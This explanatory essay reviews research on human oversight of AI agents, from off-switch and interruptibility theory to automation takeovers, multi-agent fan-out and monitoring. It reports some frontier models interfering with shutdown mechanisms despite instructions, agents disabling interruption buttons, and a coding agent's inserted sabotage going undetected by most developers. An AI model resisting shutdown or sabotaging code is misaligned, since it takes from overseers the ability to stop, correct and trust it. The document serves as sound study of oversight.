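*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and bring it in. The designers want the robot to go outside, but these interruptions can teach it to stay indoors.

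Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of an action in slightly different ways:

Q-learning: reward now + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward now + γ × value of the next action actually taken

γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9, going outside earns nothing by itself, carrying a box is worth 1, and an interrupted trip is worth 0. Ignoring anything later, Q-learning values going outside at 0.9 even when it rains, because carrying a box is still the best next action. That is more than the 0.6 for sorting. Sarsa's estimate is 0.9 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, which averages 0.45. This is less than 0.6, so a robot using Sarsa stays inside.

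Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop it from eventually learning to act as though no one would ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions and that Sarsa has it after a simple change. To let the agent explore enough, attempts to interrupt it must sometimes fail during learning, which is awkward for a safety device, although their chance of success can approach 100 per cent over time.

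*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a simple test in which an agent can take a longer route to press a button that disables its interruption mechanism. An agent trained with Q-learning has no reason to press the button. Policy gradient methods, which are widely used to train language models, don't guarantee this, though they can sometimes be modified to do so.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) look for a reason an agent would want to keep its off switch. In their model, a robot wants what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

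Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot waits for the person to decide, and the person always judges correctly, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone because it learns from the person's decision whether the plan is good.

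This reason to wait is weaker if the person makes mistakes. Let q be the probability that the person judges the plan correctly, whether it is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 10q − 4, which is more than 2 only if q is above 0.6. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that the plan is good, q has to be above 0.95. In this example, the robot has reason to defer only to someone whose judgement is more reliable than its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic pattern of human error but find a similar trade-off. For example, they say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

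The robot also has little reason to wait for someone who approves nearly everything. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. If a person refused bad plans at that rate and allowed every good one, waiting would be worth about 2.5, barely more than acting at once.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors. The argument still depends on the robot's goal being what is best for the person, and on the robot treating the person's decision as evidence of what that is. A language model's training doesn't guarantee either condition.

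### Choosing when to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the idea to a series of decisions. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, while the person chooses whether to trust or oversee. The person can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the person is overseeing, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, if the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the person can't be worse off. The agent's and the person's incentives must be closely linked, and the person must not benefit simply from being asked. The easiest way to meet these conditions is to give both the same reward, but then the result is almost automatic, since anything that helps one helps the other. Making the agent's reward match what the person cares about is harder.

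In one simulation, an unsafe action carries a penalty of 50 points, and asking and overseeing carry a penalty of 0.1 each. For a single decision, oversight that prevents the unsafe action is therefore worth the combined penalty of 0.2 if the probability of that action is above 0.2 ÷ 50, or 0.4 per cent. An agent trained with penalties like these learns to ask about risky steps and leave the person alone otherwise.

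Overman and Bayati also trained language models on scenarios such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent consulted its "human" supervisor at 99.4 per cent of risky points and 3.9 per cent of safe ones. But the supervisor was another language model, trained alongside the agent, and it oversaw almost every risky step. Real supervisors are much less consistent. The researchers had also decided which points were risky, whereas an agent in real use has to recognise them itself.

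### Whether current models stop when told

Schlatter and colleagues (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found in experiments that recent models differed greatly in whether they allowed a shutdown that would leave their task unfinished. Some interfered with the shutdown mechanism even when explicitly told not to. The strength and clarity of the instruction affected whether models obeyed it. They were also less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message.

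An agent trained to finish tasks could plausibly treat a stop message as another obstacle, so these experiments don't show that models have a general desire to survive. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns records of agents' work into shutdown tests, found that the reasons agents gave for continuing included putting the task first, though the reasons they gave may not be the real cause.

An agent may also have good reason to doubt a stop message. *ShutdownMod* notes that if a model can't verify who sent the message, its response may partly reflect that uncertainty. An agent that obeyed every "stop" it read would be easy to sabotage, since anyone could put the word on a web page. A stop button in the owner's account avoids this problem if ordinary software checks who pressed it and halts the program, because the model doesn't have to judge whether the request is genuine.

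## Switching from automatic to manual operation

Stopping the agent may leave the ticket buyer with a half-finished purchase. To take over, the buyer presses "Take over task", works out what the agent has already done, chooses Saturday, and either pays or gives the task back to the agent. Pilots and drivers go through similar stages when they take over from automation, but they usually have much less time.

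A person can start a takeover by pressing a button, and an agent can start one by asking for help when it reaches a login page. A person can safely ignore an optional request from a system, but a driver who misses a mandatory one may crash.

The person also has to know which tasks they have taken over and which are still automated. Many automated systems have several modes, settings that determine what the automation does and how it responds to commands. For example, a pilot can control the aircraft's path by hand while the automation controls the engines. If the display doesn't show this division clearly, a task may go undone because the pilot thinks the automation is handling it.

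Next, the person needs to know the state of the task. The ticket buyer can see what is in the basket, but the page may not show that the agent tried Saturday and found it sold out. When the buyer gives the task back, the agent needs the same kind of information. CowPilot supplies it as a record of the user's steps. Without that record, an agent might change the buyer's Saturday tickets back to Sunday.

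All this takes time:

time needed = time to notice + time to understand + time to act + time to steady the system

A takeover prevents the harm only if this total is shorter than the time left before the harm occurs. A browser agent can usually wait while the buyer reads the page, although the museum may hold the tickets for only ten minutes. An aircraft, by contrast, keeps moving while its pilots work out what is wrong.

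### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of why takeovers go badly is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. It is mainly about industrial plants where operators watched automatic controls and took over in abnormal conditions. Designers automated whatever they could and left operators an arbitrary collection of tasks. When a plant needs a manual takeover, something has probably gone wrong, so the operator has to do unusual things and needs more skill than average. But automation has taken away the routine work that used to keep operators skilled.

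When operators stop controlling a process by hand, their physical control skills decline first. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots the target and then overcorrects. These skills, especially timing, fade without use, so an expert who has only been watching may perform like a beginner. If the readings then swing up and down, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant has a fault or their own last action was too strong. Correcting their own mistakes also adds to their work when the plant may already have a fault.

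People also lose knowledge they rarely use. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching without practice leaves them with facts they only partly understand and soon forget. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. In that time they went beyond the current readings and built up predictions and decisions that would help them later. Someone who has to take over suddenly starts without these and must act on minimal information.

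Watching the automation doesn't fully solve this, partly because attention declines over time, as it does with approval prompts. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A browser agent hides its failure if it can't find a price and estimates one without telling the user.

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how much time there is. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the process can safely run for several minutes while a person investigates, that person can handle the shutdown. Failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response. If no reliable one exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. When failures develop less quickly, operators can "buy time" with responses they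 have rehearsed until they are almost automatic.

The paper argues from observation and earlier studies, so it doesn't show how large the effects are. However, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* examined three areas where technology has a critical role and found that the ironies remained, even though systems had become faster and more reliable.

### Recovery after the automation fails

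Human factors researchers call the difficulty of resuming control the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it by giving people an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, to help with a navigation task. When the system failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to make decisions, and this delay was associated with lower situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris suggested that people had shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it. The effect depended heavily on how much control people had kept, and intermediate levels of automation seemed the best compromise.

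In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a design as more automated if it did more of a given function, such as analysing information, or took on later functions, such as choosing and carrying out actions.

Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers compared rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau. In its simplest form, without ties, it is:

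τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose people recover best with the least automated of three designs, worst with the middle one, and moderately well with the most automated. Recovery improves with more automation in one of the three pairs of designs and worsens in the other two, so τ is (1 − 2) ÷ 3, or about −0.33. It would be 1 if recovery improved with every increase in automation, and −1 if it worsened every time.

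| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help in normal operation but make recovery worse. The fall in workload narrowly missed statistical significance. The analysis used ranks, so it shows the direction of the effects but not their size in seconds or errors.

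The trade-off looked sharpest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. Across six experiments that spanned this change, the average was 0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for recovery. Onnasch and colleagues suggested that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation. That would be a problem for supervisors of browser agents, which choose nearly every action. Judging by the published table, however, only two of the six experiments measured recovery, so the −0.90 average is much less reliable than it appears.

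Individual results also varied. In the meta-analysis, the dynamic control experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) showed better situation awareness with more automation (τ = 0.60) and virtually no relationship between automation and recovery (0.03). Most of the 18 experiments used students, though the few with experts showed no clear difference. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that data like these can predict performance in complex workplaces at all. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should develop design principles by observing complex systems directly. Their objection is a good reason not to treat the averages as forecasts for a power station or a company's software, but the experiments still show that the problem can occur in fairly simple tasks.

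### Mode confusion

A person can't take over properly if they are wrong about what the automation is doing. Mode confusion occurs when someone acts as though a system is in one mode when it is in another. Endsley lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg as a possible example. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at 140 knots would be a descent of only about 800 feet per minute.

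In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how well airline pilots understood these modes. Twenty pilots flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737 trainer. Fourteen were experienced with its automation, and the other six were finishing their training on it. Most had no difficulty with routine tasks, such as changing the route.

The researchers also asked the pilots how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed, if a pilot pulled the thrust levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, which controls engine power, it would push them forward again. The pilot would seem to have taken over, but the engines could return to takeoff power. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out disconnecting the autothrottle, and only three of those realised the omission when asked about it directly.

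Only five pilots could name both of the main mode labels they should expect to see during takeoff. Later, the researchers switched off the simulated radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display where the guidance had disappeared. A missing symbol is a poor warning, and it is similarly hard to notice from a log that an agent never visited a particular website.

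Sarter and Woods attributed such problems to weak feedback from the displays and gaps in what pilots understood about the automation. Each can make the other worse, because unclear displays make it harder to learn from experience, and a pilot who misunderstands the system may not know where to look. Pilots can also fly for years using a few familiar modes, so neither they nor their employers discover the gaps in their understanding until something unusual happens.

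### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco, killing three of its 291 passengers. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* describes how taking over from the automation changed one of its modes without the crew noticing.

The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode that he expected to make it descend faster. But the altitude set in the system was above the aircraft, so the automation began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot to control the aircraft's path himself and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it doesn't control airspeed, so he had also taken over the speed without meaning to.

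A Boeing 777 shows the autothrottle's mode in a short label on the pilots' main flight displays. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noted the change to HOLD. According to *Operational Factors*, an NTSB presentation on the investigation, the pilot flying had made the earlier mode selection without calling it out, just before his colleague set the wing flaps. *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01* says the colleague's attention was probably on the flaps.

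Noticing the label might not have been enough. The accident report found that the pilot flying misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle worked together, including what happened when someone overrode the throttles. The display was accurate, but someone with that misunderstanding could easily think "HOLD" meant the system was holding the speed.

The crew noticed at about 200 feet that the aircraft was too low and too slow, but they did not try to climb away until it was below 100 feet, when it no longer could. A little earlier it had been descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, or 100 feet every five seconds. The NTSB also blamed fatigue, poor monitoring, inadequate training and documentation that did not explain the automation well enough. The case is therefore strong evidence that mode confusion can contribute to a disaster, but not that a better label alone would have prevented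 this one.

Software agents create similar risks. A programmer who wrongly believes Claude Code is in Manual mode may expect a prompt that never comes. Someone who stops only Gemini Spark's browsing and then buys the Saturday tickets by hand could end up with two sets if Spark continues the task.

### Taking back the wheel

On the engineering association SAE's standard scale for driving automation, a level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it and keep watching the road. At level 3, the driver may do other things but must be available to take over when the car signals.

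Researchers often measure the time from a request to take over until the driver touches the wheel, steers or brakes. They also measure how well the person drives afterwards, including how steadily the car stays in its lane and how close it comes to other vehicles. In simulators, drivers typically respond within a few seconds, but their steering can take much longer to settle.

Suppose a driver travelling at 100 km/h has both hands on the wheel after 3 seconds but needs 30 seconds to drive steadily. The car covers about 83 metres before the driver's hands are on the wheel and 833 metres before the driving is steady. A designer who considered only the 3 seconds might think that five seconds was more than enough for a takeover.

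A driver can grasp the wheel without understanding the traffic, but to change lanes safely they have to know what is beside and behind the car, how fast other vehicles are approaching and what caused the takeover request. Someone who swerves at once to avoid a stopped lorry may hit a car in the next lane. In terms of the four probabilities, a fast response helps the supervisor act in time but doesn't ensure that the action works.

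Doing something else while the car drives can leave the driver with an outdated picture of the road, and having to put down a phone delays the driver's first movement. Supervising can be difficult even without another activity. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe conflicting evidence from cars that drivers are supposed to supervise. Some studies found an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same level as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on. The meta-analysis examines what drivers do before any takeover, which matters because a driver who was looking elsewhere has more to find out when the request comes.

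An earlier warning gives the driver time to look around before acting. The car can give one only if it recognises the problem in advance, as it can with the end of a mapped motorway. If it doesn't detect a fault, the driver has to start the takeover and may not know that one is needed.

### How people take over from browser agents

A browser agent can often stop safely and wait, so the ticket buyer doesn't need to react as quickly as a driver. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) studied when people step in and whether they give control back. They asked 20 people to each do 20 web tasks with CowPilot, ten set by the researchers and ten they chose themselves. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, records each action in the 400 tasks, who took it and what was on the page.

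On the set tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person took 1.6. On people's own tasks, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. The person's steps took 24 of the 117 seconds on a typical set task and 14 of the 86 seconds on a typical task of their own. The paper also reports totals of 2,748 agent actions and 1,476 human actions, but these are a poor guide to how much of the work people did, because the averages imply only about 500 human actions.

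People sometimes took over because the agent had made a mistake or was repeating an action that didn't work. Sometimes they realised only when they saw the agent choose that they had left out a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste. They also helped when the agent couldn't handle a menu or a captcha (a test meant to keep automated programs out). Some stopped the agent before it made a mistake because an earlier attempt had gone wrong, especially if the mistake would be hard to undo.

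Guo and colleagues described each person by how often they intervened, how many steps they took, how late these came and how often they gave control back. They calculated the last of these as:

handback rate = interventions followed by another agent action ÷ all interventions

An algorithm then sorted the 20 people into four groups:

| Pattern | How often people intervened | What happened afterwards |
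|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | The agent did nearly everything |
| Hands-on | Often, and fairly late in the task | Control went back and forth |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | People usually gave control back |
| Takeover | Seldom, and usually late | People tended to finish the task themselves |

The groups suggest that a single design may not suit everyone. A collaborative user needs an easy way to hand the task back, while someone in the takeover group mainly needs to know what remains to be done. But the researchers told the algorithm to find four groups, and 20 people are too few to show that most users fit one of them. A low handback rate is also ambiguous, because a person who distrusts the agent and a person who only presses the final button both leave it with nothing more to do.

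### Predicting when a person will step in

Guo and colleagues used the records to train models to predict, before each agent action, whether the user would intervene. Accurate predictions would let the agent ask for help at the right moment instead of at every step or never. Training raised Gemma 27B's accuracy from 23.9 to 85.3 per cent and Llava 8B's from 18.3 to 81.7 per cent.

The gains are much less impressive than they look. Users intervened at only about one step in seven, so a program that always predicted "no intervention" would also be right 85.3 per cent of the time. The published scores make it possible to work out roughly what the two versions of Gemma did on the 251 test steps:

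| | Interventions predicted correctly | Interventions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma before training | 34 | 3 | 188 |
| Gemma after training | 8 | 29 | 8 |
| Always predicting "no intervention" | 0 | 37 | 0 |

Before training, the model predicted that the user would intervene at almost every step. After training, half of its predicted interventions were correct, but it missed most of the interventions users made. Asking users only when the trained model predicts an intervention would interrupt them far less often. That would benefit users, especially those who can still step in without being asked, but it would be a poor safeguard for someone who stopped watching because they expected the agent to ask.

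The predictions are also limited by what the people who supplied the data noticed. If nobody noticed that the agent had guessed a price, that step is recorded as one where the agent should continue. A model trained to imitate supervisors can learn when they typically object, but it can't learn from these labels which errors they overlooked.

The researchers then built the predictions into an agent called PlowPilot, leaving the part that carried out the tasks unchanged. Sixteen people used it and rated it on effort, control, speed and whether it followed their preferences, among other things. Their ratings averaged 36.8 per cent higher than those for CowPilot.

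The comparison was not randomised. Four participants had used CowPilot in the original study, and the other 12 had never used it. The researchers found no significant difference between returning and new users on four of the six questions. For the other two, they reported only that p was above 0.01, which doesn't rule out a significant difference at the usual threshold of 0.05. Returning users might also have become better at working with agents.

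The ratings don't measure how many errors people prevented. An agent that interrupts less can feel more useful even if its user catches fewer mistakes.

### Keeping the skill to take over

People are more likely to lose skills that take years to learn than simple ones, such as choosing a date when buying a ticket. By Bainbridge's argument, a programmer who lets an agent write most of the code will gradually lose both the general ability to find faults and familiarity with that particular program. Pausing the agent gives the programmer time to relearn the program by reading the code, but it can't quickly restore the ability to find faults. New programmers may be at greater risk than experienced ones, because they might never develop that ability.

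Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, where that was impractical, having them practise on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions, and one that changes over time to learn to handle faults that develop gradually. The equivalent for programmers might be to fix some bugs without the agent or to practise on a copy of the live system, though either would use up some of the time the agent saves.

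Practice on known faults also has limits, because people can't simulate faults they haven't imagined. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. Training people to follow written procedures is a poor substitute when they are there to handle cases the procedures don't cover.

Sarter and Woods reached a similar conclusion about pilots, some of whom could recite facts about the automation but couldn't use them in flight. They called for training that covers unusual situations and changes between modes, and that continues after pilots qualify. People who use AI agents could likewise practise taking over halfway through a task, finding out what the agent has done and giving the work back.

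Training can also expose people to failures of the automation. Onnasch and colleagues cite earlier work by Bahner and colleagues in which experiencing these failures during training affected how people later used an automated aid. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included this training, so their participants may have recovered less well than people who had practised handling failures.

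Bainbridge pointed out that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice in ordinary work. Employers may find this hard to accept after paying for automation to save labour. Some operators seem to have understood the value of practice. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual.

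## Supervising long runs and many agents at once

A ticket buyer with one agent can follow its trace and step in when it picks Sunday. With ten agents, the buyer could read only one trace at a time and would miss whatever happened in the other nine meanwhile, even if each trace were as clear as before.

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 experienced developers who already run several coding agents in parallel, most commonly three, often to fill the time spent waiting for one of them. The developers missed requests for input, lost track of which agent was doing what and struggled to catch up after interruptions. Long and colleagues also cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about five, so ten agents can write 60 to 90 times faster than their supervisor reads. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*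 (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents outpace their overseers, and warns that this point can pass unnoticed long before anything fails.

### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers have a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number fan-out and calculate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working well again.

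fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each agent can run unattended for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, one person can supervise an estimated 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5 agents. While one agent runs, the supervisor can spend 3 minutes on each of the other four, then return to the first just as it needs help.

This schedule leaves the supervisor no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell, who later extended the formula, cite studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. At that limit, the supervisor can work for 10.5 minutes of each 15-minute cycle, enough for only three agents.

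Interaction time also tends to rise with the number of robots. It includes choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and turning the plan into a command. Olsen and Goodrich think understanding the situation probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. If keeping track of several agents raises interaction time from 3 minutes to 4, the estimate falls from five agents to four.

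### Agents that wait for help

The formula is accurate only if every agent gets help as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An agent may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem. If these delays average 1 and 2 minutes, the estimate becomes 12 ÷ (3 + 3) + 1 = 3.

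Cummings and Mitchell measured such delays with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each participant supervised four simulated drones on missions to attack air defences. They changed the drones' plans when something unexpected happened and answered questions from a simulated commander. One 30-minute session required 7 changes of plan and another required 13.

Three people used each of four versions of the software. One showed the schedule as a table, and another as a timeline. A third added warnings about busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

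Most of the waiting came from problems that people hadn't noticed. These delays averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues, and their share of all waiting rose from 63 per cent in the easier session to 72 per cent in the harder one. Including the delays lowered the estimated fan-out in the harder session by 36 to 67 per cent, with the smallest reduction for the most automated version of the software.

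The warnings about busy periods backfired because people became absorbed in improving the future schedule and neglected drones that needed help immediately. Their queues were as long as those of people who had only the table. Three people per version is too few to show how the versions compare in general. Everyone supervised four drones, so the fan-out figures are calculations, not counts of how many drones each person could handle.

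### Review that grows with the run

Agents that can work alone for longer should raise fan-out only if review time grows more slowly than working time. If 12 minutes of work needs 3 minutes of review and an hour needs 15, one person can supervise an estimated five agents in both cases. If the hour of work needs 20 minutes of review, perhaps because later steps depend on earlier ones, the estimate falls to four.

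Even a short task can leave a lot to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Their 7,230-word log would take half an hour to read at 238 words a minute, the average speed that Long and colleagues cite.

An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed human review of 29.6 per cent of its work and the other 39.2 per cent. Many organisations limit the problem by keeping runs short. The paper also cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68 per cent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

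Time spent on review also helps only if the person makes the right checks. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. A supervisor with five agents could keep to the 15-minute schedule and still send an agent back to work without catching its mistake.

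### How developers supervise agents at work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents. Sixteen of them used agents several times a week. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers rarely watched an agent in real time. Most never chose to look at its reasoning, and those who did only glanced at it. Instead, the developers relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent partway through was unreliable, and one developer found it better to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

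They exercised most of their control before the agent started. Some maintained a file of standing instructions for each project or listed actions the agent must never take, while others kept the default settings. They drafted plans with the agent, and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves to show it the right approach. They also divided large jobs into small parts they could test separately. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this reduced the need for live watching, because each run was short and its result was fairly easy to check.

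Developers exercised the rest of their control afterwards, when they reviewed the code. One developer, whose code had to fit into a larger system, read and approved every line, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Review could be slow because the code was unfamiliar, and because an agent asked to fix one fault might change something else, so the developer had to check everything again.

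To save time, developers often assumed that the agent had followed its plan and that code was correct if it passed the tests. They skimmed summaries, and they tended to trust the agent when they didn't know the programming language or library. One gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the two agreed. These shortcuts are reasonable ways to find some errors, but an agent can depart from its plan, tests can miss an important case, and two agents can make the same mistake.

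The interviews are good evidence of how experienced users divide their attention, and they fit Anthropic's finding that people approve more actions automatically as they gain experience. They don't show how many errors the developers missed, and they date from July and August 2025. The tasks were also fairly small, and someone who gives an agent several hours of work can't rely as easily on a quick check at the end.

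### Directing attention with automatic monitors

A supervisor with several agents has to decide which one to look at. Olsen and Goodrich describe three ways to do this with robots. The system can show each robot in turn, display them all and let the person choose, or calculate which one most needs attention. The calculation saves the person effort, but if it uses a poor measure, it can work worse than showing each robot in turn. If a security system shows guards the cameras with the most movement, they will see a lot of waving trees in a windstorm. If a system ranks robots by lack of progress, it may keep sending the operator to one with a broken wheel that the operator should abandon.

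Automatic monitors can do similar work for AI agents. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025), a report by researchers from universities, companies and civil society, describes monitors that track an agent's behaviour, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or alert a person. It recommends stronger monitoring when the stakes are high, when actions are hard to reverse, and when an agent has broad abilities, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. No single check catches every failure, so some should run before an action, some during it and some across several steps.

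A typical monitor scores each event and raises an alert if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. In an invented example, ten agents take 2,000 actions a day, 20 of them harmful. With a low threshold, the monitor flags 18 harmful actions and 400 harmless ones. Raising the threshold reduces these to 12 and 40.

The supervisor has two hours a day for alerts and needs two minutes for each, so they can check 60. With the high threshold, they can check all 52 alerts and find all 12 harmful actions among them. With the low threshold, there are 418 alerts, and checking 60 at random would uncover only two or three harmful actions. The low threshold would therefore prevent less harm unless the supervisor had more time or checked the highest-scoring alerts first.

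Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, report that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. They recommend that companies concentrate monitoring on risky uses, for example by watching an agent that checks loan applications more closely than one that summarises meetings. Monitoring also requires suitable records, and a later report from Partnership on AI found that current agent frameworks don't produce them consistently.

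Monitoring's use of computing is easier to reduce than its use of human attention. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computing for one set of safety classifiers from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent by running a light check on everything and saving the heavier analysis for the small share that looked risky. These classifiers look for policy violations in a model's output, so the result is little guide to how well people would handle alerts about agents.

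Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot, which combines a planning tool and a log with a dashboard showing which coding agents need input. Sixteen developers did short tasks with and without it. With it, they completed tasks at a 63 per cent higher rate and supervised an average of one more agent at their busiest moment. They also reported that it took less effort to keep track of the agents, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting them. A dashboard can easily show that an agent is waiting for an answer, but an agent that finishes the wrong work without raising any doubts may look successful.

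Accurate alerts can fail too. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code.

### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agent design damages the abilities supervisors need ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They extend Bainbridge's argument about lost skills to AI agents, and add that people who approve a long series of routine steps get used to skimming.

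They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems, so if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident plans that are easy to skim. Users would then tend to check plans even less.

They propose remedies for both the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. Builders could ask supervisors to record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, or to state what assumption their approval depends on. They could also present related actions as one batch. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly work without AI, and remove targets that reward speed over scrutiny. Planting known errors in an agent's work would test whether supervisors were still checking it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring supervisors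 in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the data.

Older research on automation, including evidence that people lose vigilance and skills, substantially supports their argument. Much of the newer evidence is less direct. It includes studies of critical thinking among AI users, a study of brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, and developers' accounts of their own experience. These make lasting harm to agent supervisors plausible, but they don't measure how much worse someone becomes at catching an agent's errors after months of supervision, so the feedback loop is still a hypothesis.

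Mitchell and colleagues give a good reason to expect that people will find it harder to adapt to agents than they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to follow as they happen. People could still improve with training.

The remedies also take up the attention they are meant to protect. An extra question lengthens each interaction, which lowers fan-out. That may be worthwhile if the supervisor catches more errors, but an employer who counts only finished tasks would see lower output.

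### The case for selective supervision

Since nobody can check everything, another approach is to choose carefully what to check. Passi and Singh argue for selective transparency, in which a display shows the few cues that would reveal a serious failure in time to act. The right cues depend on the task and the user. An expert doing high-stakes work may need detailed records, while a novice may need alerts and simple summaries. This approach is compatible with Passi's paper with Mitchell and Ghosh. They also treat attention as scarce, and want to reserve it for decisions that need human judgement.

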